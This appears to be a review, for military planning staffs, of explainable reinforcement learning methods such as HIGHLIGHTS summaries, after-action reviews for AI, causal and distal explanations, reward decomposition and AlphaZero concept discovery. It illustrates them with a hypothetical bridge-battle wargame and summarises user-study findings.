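HIGHLIGHTS would choose the moment at 12:05, when Blue is under fire, because a wrong order then can lose Blue the unit. A wrong order on the empty road delays Blue by five seconds, which it can make up.

In the published experiments, the algorithm ran 50 simulated games and kept a list of the five most important states. When it found a state more important than the least important one on the list, the new state replaced it. Each chosen state became a 40-step clip, with ten steps after the state, so viewers could see what led up to it and what followed. After choosing a state, the algorithm waited 50 steps before considering another, which prevented overlapping clips.

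Five important moments may all look alike, such as five narrow escapes from artillery. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. A moderately important river crossing can then stay in the summary, because each new escape is compared with an earlier escape instead.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on people recruited online, using three agents that had learned to play a version of Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points. Participants watched clips of two agents without seeing the scores and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned a small bonus each time they picked the better agent.

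In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS, by picking clips at random, and by taking the first clips of the game. The odds of a correct choice (right choices per wrong one) were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. For example, if 60 choices in 100 were right with random clips, about 78 would be right with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

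The odds were 12 times as high as with the first clips of the game. The opening was especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best one took more risks early and looked reckless. An officer who watches a trace from the start and stops when time runs out could form a similarly wrong impression.

A second experiment, with 48 people, found that HIGHLIGHTS and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV both led to better choices than random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also did better than HIGHLIGHTS when the two agents were closest in skill. One of its clips showed a ghost catching the weakest agent, and participants often mentioned this when they explained their choice.

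People's confidence did not always match their accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips in only one comparison, and participants were no more confident with it there. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary may think it is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

The participants only had to decide which agent played better, which a viewer can do without understanding either agent's strategy. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly notes that earlier user studies focused on how proficient an agent seemed. It proposes choosing moments by more than the gap in value, so that viewers also learn about an agent's limitations. HIGHLIGHTS is still a common point of comparison. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it as the baseline in a user study, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition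 for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) adds charts that break down the expected reward at each chosen moment.

### How HIGHLIGHTS can miss a slow build-up

Because HIGHLIGHTS scores one decision at a time, it can overlook a strategy made of many small steps. Between minutes 15 and 30 of the bridge battle, Blue 1 and Blue 3 each receive 180 orders as they move up under cover. The policy would correct a single wrong order five seconds later, so the best and worst actions might never differ by more than 0.01.

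But if both units stayed where they were for the whole 15 minutes, they would reach the bridge too late to exploit the reserve's absence, and Blue's chance of winning might fall from 80 to 35 per cent. The advance as a whole would then matter more than the retreat under fire, but none of its 360 orders would get into the summary. The clip of the retreat wouldn't help either, because it would run from about 09:40 to 12:55 and the Red reserve doesn't drive north until 19:40.

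The pairs who missed new bases while they watched fights had a similar problem, so this kind of summary may reinforce an expert's bias towards combat. Amir and Amir suggest measuring importance over a whole stretch of play. At the bridge, an analyst could do this by holding both units back for 15 minutes and replaying the battle many times. This takes much more computing than comparing values the policy has already learned, and somebody has to decide which stretches to test.

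The number of possible actions causes another difficulty. Pac-Man has at most four moves in any state, but a unit in a wargame may have thousands, and some of them are nearly always disastrous. If Blue 2 could fire on its own side at any moment, the gap between its best and worst actions would always be large, and every moment would look important. The paper proposes other measures for such cases, such as one based on how much the values of all the actions vary.

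HIGHLIGHTS also relies on the agent's own reward estimates. An agent that has never encountered an ambush may estimate about the same reward whether or not it drives into a wood full of Red infantry. HIGHLIGHTS would then score that moment as unimportant and leave out a mistake that an officer would want to see. The paper also suggests having several different agents score the same states, which would help if at least one of them had learned about ambushes.

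### The Army's review, adapted for AI

Even when the moments are well chosen, experts still have to work out what to ask about each one. The US Army has used a procedure for this since the mid-1970s, the *after-action review*, in which soldiers and a leader go over a training exercise together. They compare what was supposed to happen with what did happen, discuss why, and agree on what to do differently. An analysis of 61 studies found that such reviews had a moderate benefit overall.

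Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, adapted this procedure for people who have to judge an AI. Their version, the after-action review for AI (AAR/AI), has seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the situation and the rules of the review.
2. The facilitator explains what the AI is trying to achieve.
3. The assessor says what should happen in the next few rounds.
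4. The assessor watches those rounds and describes what happened.
5. The assessor says why it happened and notes anything good, bad or interesting on a card. The assessor then studies the AI's explanation and says why the AI acted as it did.
6. The assessor says what the AI should have done differently, and whether they would let it make such decisions for them.
7. After going through steps 3 to 6 for each part of the game, the assessor looks back over the whole of it.

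The Army reviews an exercise as a group, whereas one person carries out AAR/AI. In the third step, soldiers can compare events with their commander's stated intent, but a policy has none, so AAR/AI assessors compare events with their own expectations instead. At the bridge, an officer might write that Blue 2 should cross the ford. If Blue 2 turns back, the officer has a specific surprise to explain and can't easily claim to have expected the retreat.

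Mai and colleagues tried the review on 11 students who knew strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. They used a simplified StarCraft game in which two AI players send troops down two lanes towards each other's bases. In each round, a player decides which lane to build in and how much to spend on three types of troops, each of which beats one of the others. The AI's explanation was a diagram of its search, which looked two rounds ahead. The diagram showed the four actions the AI rated highest, the enemy's likely replies, the resulting situation, and the estimated chance of winning.

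Each step led the students to think about something different. They mostly talked about possible events when asked what should happen next, and mostly gave advice on how to play when asked what they would change. About 15 per cent of the points the researchers coded were about why the AI did or didn't do something, compared with about 3 per cent of the commentators' explanations. The comparison is rough because the students were asked "why" outright, but it suggests that people will look for reasons if they are given the time and told to.

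Almost all the students said the review helped, and several praised it for keeping their thinking organised or logical. The researchers also classified the students' answers on a scale teachers use for levels of learning, and all 11 students reached the level of evaluating the AI's decisions at least once. However, the scale classifies kinds of thinking, so a student could reach that level with an incorrect evaluation.

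Some students misunderstood how the AI worked. Several believed that it had a long-term strategy, and one said that "it was a whole game plan from the beginning". The agent looked only two rounds ahead, so it had no such plan, and the diagram did not show one. CADET's judges made a similar mistake about that software.

Another student asked to see the AI's worst options as well as its best. Later versions of the diagram showed a different selection of actions, and the version used in the fault-finding experiment included two of the lowest-rated ones.

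*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) extended this work with a second study comparing two explanations of the same agent. One group saw only the value the AI gave to each action, while the other also saw the situations the AI predicted would follow. Using the review, people with the fuller explanation showed that some of the AI's predictions were false.

A prediction about events is much easier to check than a probability alone. If Blue's explanation gives crossing the bridge a value of 0.8, an officer can't tell from a single battle whether that number is right. If it also predicts that two Red vehicles will be left at the bridge in one minute, the officer can wait and count them.

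### Whether the review helps people find faults

The strongest evidence for the review comes from a controlled experiment by Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. They randomly assigned 65 people to look for problems in the AI's reasoning, 33 with the review and 32 without it. All had at least ten hours of experience with strategy games and no training in AI. Both groups watched the same game, predicted the AI's next action at two points and then saw the same diagrams.

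Participants in the review group also had to say why the AI acted as it did and what they would change. They worked through the diagram one row at a time and could label every problem. The comparison group only had to say what the AI had just done, and could search the diagram in any order.

The diagrams contained ten faults, five at each point in the game. In one, the AI predicted that its enemy would have two units of a certain type in the next round, although the enemy had only one building that made them and each building could produce only one unit per round. In another, the AI had apparently swapped the two sides' chances of winning. The faults arose naturally during the AI's training, but the researchers exaggerated some that were too subtle to notice. Participants earned credit for marking the right place and for describing the fault correctly.

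| Average per participant | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a fault | 18% | 12% |

People who report more problems usually find more faults by luck, but their reports should also be less accurate. The review group reported more problems, and its reports were more accurate. More people in that group found each of the ten faults, and the comparison group missed one fault entirely.

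Khanna and colleagues write that people with the review were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault. That figure is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of probabilities exaggerates the difference. On average, the review group found about 2.3 of the ten faults and the comparison group 0.8, so "about three times as many" is a better description.

Some of that gain may come from extra time, because the review group spent significantly longer on the task. The experiment can't separate the effect of time from the effects of the questions, the labels and the rule about finishing each row. If most of the benefit came from searching the diagram row by row, a simple checklist might serve a staff nearly as well as the full review. The two groups gave similar answers on a workload questionnaire, though about a fifth of the participants didn't complete it.

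Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the ten known faults, and about four in five of the problems they reported did not match any of them. Some of those reports may still have been useful. The researchers told participants that anything they considered a problem was a problem, but counted only the known faults when scoring, so a good objection to the AI's choice of troops would have counted as a false alarm.

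Nearly all the faults made the AI's predictions inconsistent with one another or with the rules of the game, so a careful reader could find them by counting units or comparing rows. Participants who labelled problems in terms of counting, the game's rules or the AI's predictions tended to score higher. An officer who checks a trace this way might well notice Blue 3's impossible river crossing. Recognising that Blue's trip to the ford was a feint takes a different skill, which the experiment did not test.

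Oregon State University, where the researchers worked, reports that the results impressed DARPA, which extended the project's funding by a year. Serving officers may find AAR/AI easier to adopt than a new procedure, because many already know the Army's version. But the participants in these studies were students and other game players, so the benefit for officers is still a reasonable guess.

Researchers have since used parts of the review in other experiments. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) had 69 people watch two AI players in a variant of noughts and crosses and answer questions from AAR/AI after each game. The experiment compared an original set of explanations with a version redesigned to suit people who solve problems in different ways. It did not test the review itself, because everyone answered the same questions. People who saw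 the redesigned version described the AI's reasoning better but seem to have predicted its next moves less accurately. A staff that used only the review's open questions would have seen only the improvement, so it would be sensible to add a prediction task.

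## Explaining why a move was made: causal chains and reward breakdowns

An officer reviewing a battle fought by an AI has to explain why the AI acted as it did. Two methods are meant to provide the reason. A causal chain connects a move to the goal it serves, and a reward breakdown lists the gains and losses the AI predicted from that move.

Both methods can produce a *contrastive explanation*, which answers "why this move and not that one?" The answer depends on the alternative. If an officer asks why Blue 2 pulled back from the ford instead of driving on, the answer is about the danger ahead, but if the alternative is halting, the answer is about the danger of sitting still under shellfire. People who just ask "why?" often have an alternative in mind, and an explanation built around a different one won't help them much.

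### A graph of what each action changes

StarCraft commentators rarely explain why a player acted, so they offer few examples to copy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) draws instead on psychological research suggesting that people explain events by cause and effect. Its *action influence model* is a graph of quantities in the game, with arrows from causes to effects. Each arrow is labeled with an action, because the cause has its effect only if the AI takes that action.

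They built such a graph for a simplified version of StarCraft II with nine quantities and four actions. Supply depots let a player support more soldiers, and barracks train them. Two paths through the graph look like this:

```
workers --[build supply depot]--> supply depots --[train marine]--> fighting units --[attack]--> enemy losses

barracks --[train marine]--> fighting units --[attack]--> enemy losses
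```

People draw the arrows, and a program learns how strong each effect is. While the AI trains, the program stores what the AI observed, what it did and what happened next. From these records it fits an equation for each effect. The equation for training a marine might be

fighting units = a + b × supply depots + c × barracks

where the program finds the values of a, b and c that best match the stored games. It updates this equation only from moments when the AI actually trained a marine.

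To answer a "why" question, the program follows the arrows from the action to a reward. A long chain could overwhelm the reader, so the program keeps only the first quantity that the action changes, the last quantity before the reward, and the reward itself. The supply depot's chain is too short to lose anything, but a chain for the bridge battle might be longer:

```
send Blue 2 to the ford
    → Red reserve's distance from the bridge
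    → Red vehicles defending the bridge
    → Blue vehicles across the river
    → bridge held
```

The shortened answer would be that Blue 2 went to the ford to move the reserve away, because Blue needed to get vehicles across and hold the bridge. This leaves out the drop in defenders. An officer could easily fill that gap, but in an unfamiliar plan the missing link might be the only one that needed explaining. Madumal and colleagues mention that a program could instead choose which links to include based on what the reader already knows.

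### Why a supply depot and not a barracks

A "why not" answer compares two chains. In the paper's example, the AI has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 fighting units. It builds a supply depot, and a viewer asks why it didn't build a barracks. The program works out the answer in four steps:

1. It takes the current values along the chain for the supply depot. The number of depots, S, is 1.
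2. It uses the learned equations to estimate the values at which a barracks would have been the better choice. In that imagined situation, S is 3.
3. It compares the two situations and keeps only what differs, which is S = 1 against S = 3.
4. It puts the difference into a ready-made sentence, together with the goal.

The resulting explanation is that a supply depot was more desirable because the AI wanted more depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. It leaves out the numbers 1 and 3, which contain the contrast. "With three depots, it would have built a barracks" would be more useful to an officer, who could test it by giving the AI three depots.

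### Whether causal chains help people predict

Madumal and colleagues tested the method on 120 people recruited online, in four groups of 30. Participants watched five 15-second clips of the AI playing and could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked. One group received causal explanations, and another received a more detailed version with smaller actions added to the graph. A third group learned only which quantity an action was likely to increase, and the fourth received no explanations.

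Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the AI's next action after each. Four involved a causal chain they had already seen, with different numbers, and the other four required them to combine chains from different clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, so the maximum score was 16 and always answering "I don't know" would score 8. The researchers also recalculated the scores with no points for "I don't know".

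| Explanation | Mean score | Mean score with no points for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 10.10 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 8.93 |
| None | 8.53 | 8.47 |

The two columns are almost identical because people rarely said they didn't know. Judging by the differences, they did so only about six times in 960 predictions. Halving the scores in the last column gives the number of correct predictions, which was about 5.5 out of eight with causal explanations and 4.2 without any. The explanations therefore added a little over one correct prediction.

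If causal explanations made no difference, a gap at least this large between the two groups would occur with a probability (p) of only 0.006. The causal group also did significantly better than the group shown relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed causal explanations did not differ significantly from any of the other three conditions, so the extra detail brought no clear benefit. Showing relevant variables was hardly better than giving no explanation, perhaps because knowing that an action raises a number doesn't help much unless you also know what the number is for.

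People rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable explanations, but they didn't feel that they understood the AI significantly better. Madumal and colleagues also found no significant difference in trust. They suggest that people may need more time with the AI to develop trust, or that the AI was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If it played badly, the unchanged trust isn't evidence that the explanations failed.

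The experiment was much simpler than a planning staff's work because the AI had only four actions to choose from. Participants rated their StarCraft experience at about 2 out of 5 on average. They did slightly worse on the tasks that combined several chains, which are the ones that most resemble a new battle.

Another limitation is that someone has to draw the graph before the program can learn anything. An expert who assumed that Red's reserve would never leave the bridge would omit the arrow from Blue 2's trip to the reserve's position. The program could then never give the feint as a reason, however often it worked. The StarCraft equations also added effects together, but in a battle two weak attacks that achieve nothing separately may succeed together.

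### A good reason or the AI's own reason

The equations describe the game rather than the AI's policy. A follow-up study, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), points out that they therefore show why an action would be a good idea, not why the AI chose it. If an AI built a supply depot at a certain minute out of habit, the causal graph would still give a plausible military reason, but the explanation would not be faithful to the AI's actual decision. The follow-up study therefore replaces the equations with a model of the AI's choices.

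Madumal and colleagues checked how well the graph matched the AI's behaviour by using the equations to predict its next action. The predictions were right about 95 per cent of the time in StarCraft, but only about 57 per cent of the time for a simulated two-legged walker. The StarCraft result shows that the AI usually did what the graph implied would help, but the AI may have been responding to quantities other than those in the graph.

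Some policies have no general reason for their moves that an explanation could find. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI that Charles River Analytics and two universities trained to play Amidar, a 1980s video game. The AI often finished the first level and seemed to dodge its enemies cleverly, sometimes turning into a side street at the last moment. The researchers wanted to explain such a turn by showing that the AI would have gone straight on if the enemy hadn't been there.

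The researchers couldn't get sensible answers. The AI's score collapsed when they removed enemies, moved the player or marked part of the board as already visited. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so they called its actions "fundamentally unexplainable". They compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so, and has no idea what he would do in a different scene.

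An officer could write a persuasive causal chain for each of those dodges. An analyst should therefore make small changes to the battle, such as moving the Red reserve by 100 metres, before anyone explains Blue's policy. If Blue then plays badly, its moves may still win the original battle, but they offer little that a planner could use elsewhere.

Even with a sound policy, many changes could have led the AI to choose differently. Druce and colleagues illustrate the problem of choosing which to mention with an old example in which flowers die because nobody waters them. The gardener and the Queen of England could both have saved them, but only the gardener's failure seems worth mentioning. Blue 2 might have driven on if Red had no artillery, if the shells had landed further away, or if Blue 2 had been a column of heavy tanks. Researchers don't yet have a general way to choose the alternative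 that matters to the reader.

Druce and colleagues later tested causal explanations in a task where people had to act on them. Each participant defended a StarCraft base with two groups of five marines and could hand one group to an AI, which helped in some situations and hurt in others. With explanations, participants learned when to use the AI, and the team's performance improved. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. This is better evidence of a practical benefit than a prediction score, although knowing when to rely on an AI is different from learning its strategy.

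### What a move makes possible

People often explain a move by the next move it allows, whereas a causal chain lists quantities. For the study of distal explanations, 30 people watched StarCraft agents and wrote 240 explanations of the agents' actions. Many of the explanations mentioned a later action that depended on the current one. One person wrote that the AI would want a barracks so that it could train soldiers and attack.

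Psychologists call this an *opportunity chain*, in which A enables B and B causes C. Rain from a storm makes it possible for ice to form, and the next day the ice causes an accident. At the bridge, the trip to the ford enables the crossing, and the crossing wins the battle. A *distal explanation* names the later action that the current one makes possible. The program produces it from three parts:

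- a small decision tree, trained to imitate the AI, which gives the conditions under which it takes each action
- a hand-drawn causal graph, which removes any condition that has no causal connection to the action
- a neural network, trained on sequences of play, which predicts the later action that depends most on the current one

In one example, the AI trains a marine and a viewer asks why it didn't build a barracks. The earlier method's explanation is that the AI trained the marine to have more fighting units to destroy the enemy. The distal explanation adds that the AI has fewer than the ideal 18 units, and that training a marine will enable it to attack.

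The decision tree is closer to the AI's policy than the equations were, but it is still an imitation. It predicted about 97 per cent of the AI's actions in StarCraft and 68 per cent in the two-legged walker task.

Ninety people were then tested on three StarCraft II scenarios. The AI fought an enemy in one and rescued a missing unit in another. In the third, the person and the AI worked on separate parts of a map to build a series of structures together. Every participant saw all three scenarios, with a different kind of help in each: no explanation, a causal explanation or a distal one. They answered four questions per scenario, choosing between three actions and "I don't know". They predicted the AI's next action in the fighting and rescue scenarios, and chose their own next action in the building scenario.

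| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 38% correct | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Shared building task | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the shared task, where people also rated the distal explanations much more highly. The paper gives two different figures for causal explanations in the fight, but this does not affect the conclusion.

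The paper leaves the reason open. Perhaps people who knew what the AI would do next could easily work out how to support it. That would be good news for battle managers who work alongside a planning tool. The fight is the closest comparison for a staff trying to understand how one side beat another, and the advantage over causal explanations there could be due to chance.

The results also weaken the case for ordinary causal explanations. Compared with no explanation, these explanations brought a significant improvement in the fight scenario by one statistical test but not by another, and no significant improvement in the other two scenarios. People made only four predictions with each kind of explanation, half as many as in the first experiment, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

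### Splitting the expected reward into parts

A reward breakdown starts from the AI's own estimates, so nobody has to draw a graph. HIGHLIGHTS relies on a single estimate of the total reward, Q(s, a), for each action. *Reward decomposition* trains the agent to make a separate estimate for each type of reward, c, and add them up:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The agent then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose Blue earns 10 points for holding the bridge at the end and 1 for each Red vehicle destroyed, and loses 1 for each of its own vehicles destroyed. When shells land near Blue 2 at 12:05, the agent's estimates might be as follows.

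| Type of reward | Pull back | Halt | Drive on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the bridge | +8.0 | +5.5 | +4.5 |
| Red vehicles destroyed | +3.0 | +3.0 | +4.0 |
| Blue vehicles lost | −2.0 | −4.0 | −5.0 |
| Total | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to turn such numbers into a contrastive explanation. One, the *reward difference explanation*, compares two actions one type of reward at a time. Pulling back scores 3.5 points more than driving on for the bridge and 3.0 more for Blue's losses, but 1.0 less for Red's losses. It scores at least as well as halting on every type of reward.

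A *minimal sufficient explanation* is shorter because it keeps only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The 3.5 points for the bridge outweigh the 1.0 given up, so the explanation is that pulling back makes Blue more likely to hold the bridge. This is correct, but it leaves out the three vehicles that Blue expects to save, which might matter more to a commander who has to fight again the next day.

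When an agent chooses by adding up these estimates, the breakdown is an exact part of the calculation and therefore faithful, but it doesn't show where the estimates come from. An officer can see that Blue would lose five vehicles on average by driving on, but not whether the threat is the artillery or an ambush beyond the ford.

Somebody also has to divide the reward into meaningful types. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model for this, which takes the code for a reward function and rewrites it as several named parts. A bad name could mislead an officer even if the numbers were right. For instance, if a part called "protect the force" counted only vehicles, Blue could look careful while losing most of its infantry.

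### Reward bars in a simple tank game

The best-known test of reward breakdowns, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), used a game with only four choices. An AI-controlled tank sat in the middle of a map divided into quarters, and at each decision it had to attack something in one quarter. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for harm to itself or its allies.

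The researchers ran sessions with 124 people at Oregon State University and randomly assigned each session to one of four conditions. None had studied computer science or taken a course in AI, but more than three-quarters had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games. One group saw only the game and the AI's actions. Another also saw bars showing the AI's estimate of each type of reward for each action. A third saw *saliency maps* instead of bars, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the AI's estimates, and the fourth saw both. To make the maps, the researchers altered one thing at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the estimates changed.

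For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the AI's choice, then saw the actual choice and the explanation. At the end, they described how the AI made decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions against four basic ideas, such as that the AI was trying to maximise its score.

People who saw both bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither, but people who saw only one of the two did not. When the researchers compared the two groups that saw bars with the two that didn't, the bars had a significant benefit. The same comparison for saliency maps fell just short of significance.

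The bars also revealed a fault that didn't show in the AI's play. The trained AI seemed never to attack a friend unless it had no other choice, yet it predicted large penalties for harming friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training, it had sometimes acted at random to explore, and its estimates accounted for the chance that future random actions would harm friends. The estimates stayed the same after training, even though the random actions had stopped.

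Only eight people noticed this "paranoia". All of them had seen the bars, but they made up about one in eight of those who had. A faithful explanation can therefore expose a mistake in an AI's estimates, but it didn't do so reliably.

The predictions were much less encouraging. Participants did not improve over the 14 decisions in any group, and the best explanation varied from one decision to the next:

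- At four decisions, at least 75 per cent of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so there was little left to explain.
- At three others, people without explanations did best and people with both types did worst. One person without explanations correctly guessed that the AI would attack the weakest enemy, while others tried to weigh up everything they had seen.
- At one decision, everybody who had seen only reward bars was wrong. The AI's own health was crucial there, and the bars didn't show how much attention it gave to that.

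People given both explanations also ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined, 17 times against 10. An officer studying a plan after a wargame may still benefit from both, because a good description matters more than speed in that setting, but a battle manager with a minute to decide might do better with less explanation. Anderson and colleagues suggest making explanations available on demand, so that people who find a decision easy can ignore them.

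### From one move to a whole strategy

A strategy can depend on hundreds of moves, but these methods mostly explain one move at a time. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Puiutta and Veith (2020) distinguish *local* explanations of a particular decision from *global* explanations of an AI's general behaviour. They classify Madumal's causal chains as local and reward decomposition as global. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* calls reward decomposition local. That fits better, because each set of bars compares the actions available in one situation.

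That paper, which adds reward bars to HIGHLIGHTS clips, found significant benefits from both in two user studies. But explaining several moments does not explain how they fit together. At the bridge, the bars might show a high value for "holding the bridge" both when Blue 2 drives to the ford and when Blue 3 crosses the river, but they would not show that one move had set up the other.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) goes further by splitting the expected reward by time as well as by type. If R_{h,c} is the reward of type c that the agent expects h steps from now, then

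Q(s, a) = Σ_h Σ_c γ^h R_{h,c}(s, a)

where γ makes later rewards count for less. For Blue 2's first order to drive north, the breakdown might show vehicle losses around minute 12 and the reward for the bridge at minute 60. An officer could see from this that Blue accepts an early loss for a later gain, as it would in a feint. The method can also forecast events, so an analyst could ask for the chance that Red's reserve leaves the bridge in each minute.

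Only replays without Blue 2's trip to the ford would reveal the feint. Comparing that forecast for the orders "drive north" and "stay put" would not reveal it, because the forecast assumes that Blue returns to its normal policy after a single order. Told to stay put, Blue 2 would wait five seconds and then drive to the ford anyway, so the two forecasts would be almost the same.

### The opponent's share in the result

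The success of a strategy also depends on the opponent. In StarCraft, a barracks enables a player to train soldiers under the rules of the game, and this holds against any opponent. The trip to the ford enables Blue 3 to cross only because it deceives Red's commander. A distal explanation could describe both links in the same words, even though the second might fail if Red were not deceived.

Reward estimates also can't show whether a strategy is strong or the training opponents were easily fooled. They explain only why the AI preferred a move given those opponents. If Red's reserve chased Blue 2 in most of the training battles, Blue will expect a high reward for going to the ford. If the same policy then faces a commander who ignores the ford, the bars for the first order will look exactly the same, because Blue has not yet seen anything unusual.

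An explanation can include the opponent by showing the AI's predictions about both sides. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues suspect that people in the tank experiment struggled to form a coherent picture of the AI because it had no coherent model of the game. It had learned the value of each action without learning to predict what would happen next. The team therefore built an agent that predicts the results of both players' actions. This is the StarCraft agent that people later examined with the after-action review.

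The same article reports the team's comparison of two explanations of that agent. Eleven students saw the agent's predictions, and eleven others saw only the value of each action. The first group made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the second. Ten students in the first group made at least one such statement, compared with five in the second. The first group also reported nine faults, and the second reported four. The fuller explanation gave students more to talk about, but the counts don't measure how many statements were correct. Still, an officer who can see that the AI expects Red to send its whole reserve north can object that no sensible commander would do that.

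A staff could test such an objection by replaying Blue's plan against several Red commanders. If Blue wins 80 per cent of its battles against commanders who chase Blue 2 but only 35 per cent against those who keep the reserve at the bridge, the plan works because Red chases Blue 2, and the staff should next ask whether the real enemy would. A causal graph could show this if its designers made Red's decision a separate node that Blue's actions influence but do not control.

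### Teams of agents, air combat and wargames

Wargames also involve many units on each side. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that most explanation methods assume a single agent and fall short when several interact. It proposes showing each agent's recent decisions with the information that most influenced them. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) covers teams in which each agent chooses its own actions. In user studies, its summaries and explanations improved people's performance and earned higher ratings without slowing their responses. Such a method might help an officer see how six Blue units work together, but it would not by itself show how much of their success was due to Red.

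*Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) reviews explanation methods for teams of agents and adapts several of them to simulated air combat. The aim is to connect the AI's tactics with reasoning that people can follow, both for strategic planning and for training military personnel. Such explanations are likely to be most useful after a flight, because the situation in a dogfight may change before a pilot has finished reading them.

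*MIXTAPE* comes closer to what a planning staff would use. Kitware, a US software company, developed it with Penn State University and US Army funding. The tool trains teams of agents in StarCraft II scenarios, some on terrain made from real elevation data, and charts each type of reward over the course of a battle. A user can see when the agents put reaching an objective ahead of fighting, and can view two battles side by side. Another display shows a policy as a diagram of situations and the transitions between them, which Kitware found particularly helpful for understanding failures.

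Kitware intends MIXTAPE partly for commanders reviewing courses of action suggested by an AI. It describes controlled user studies as part of development but gives no results from them, so the simple tank game still provides better evidence about how people use reward breakdowns. A useful study of MIXTAPE would show officers a winning plan and ask what Red could do to defeat it. For the feint at the ford, they should answer that Red could leave its reserve at the bridge. Officers who had learned only why Blue preferred each move might not think of that.

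## Whether grandmasters can learn a strategy that a machine discovered

An officer who understands why Blue 2 pulled back from the ford may still be unable to use the idea in another battle. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of learning in chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing only against itself, for ideas that human games lack. They then tested whether four of the world's best players could apply those ideas in positions they had not seen.

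Chess players have long studied with strong programs, but they usually analyze one position at a time and look for patterns themselves, so they are likely to find patterns they already have names for. Schut and colleagues wanted a search that did not start from human labels.

### A direction in the network's activity

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. The search uses these estimates to explore sequences of moves and replies, and ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones.

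As the network evaluates a position, each of its units produces a number. The layer Schut and colleagues studied most closely has 16,384 units. They look for a list of weights, one for each unit, that gives a higher weighted sum for positions along the preferred line than for positions along a rejected one. The list defines a *direction* in the network's activity, and the weighted sum measures how far a position lies in that direction.

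If v is the list of weights, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the units' numbers t moves into the preferred and rejected lines, the task is to

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … so that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Minimising the sum pushes most of the weights to zero, which keeps the concept simple. In practice, the program must also require a minimum gap between the lines, because setting every weight to zero would otherwise satisfy every condition. An invented network with three units shows how this works.

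| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, after one move | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rejected line, after one move | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Preferred line, after two moves | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Rejected line, after two moves | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Only unit 1 is higher in the preferred line at both steps, so the simplest direction has all its weight on unit 1. This unit might respond to something like control of the centre, but the calculation doesn't show this.

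Some plans work by preventing something, such as losing a piece. For these, Schut and colleagues look for a direction along which the preferred line scores lower than the rejected lines, instead of higher. They also compare the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later, so fewer directions fit by accident.

A program that must set 16,384 weights from only a handful of comparisons can almost always find a direction that fits a single position, but most of these directions will be useless in other positions.

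### Can another network learn it, and is it new?

Schut and colleagues began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger would score about 61 per cent against the weaker. The disagreements therefore probably involve something AlphaZero learned late in its training.

For each candidate concept, they collected other positions where the same direction separated the preferred line from a rejected one. They call these positions *prototypes*. A concept passed the next filter only if a weaker network could learn from its prototypes:

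1. The researchers chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions.
2. They trained the student to match the finished version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
3. They tested it on prototypes it had not seen.
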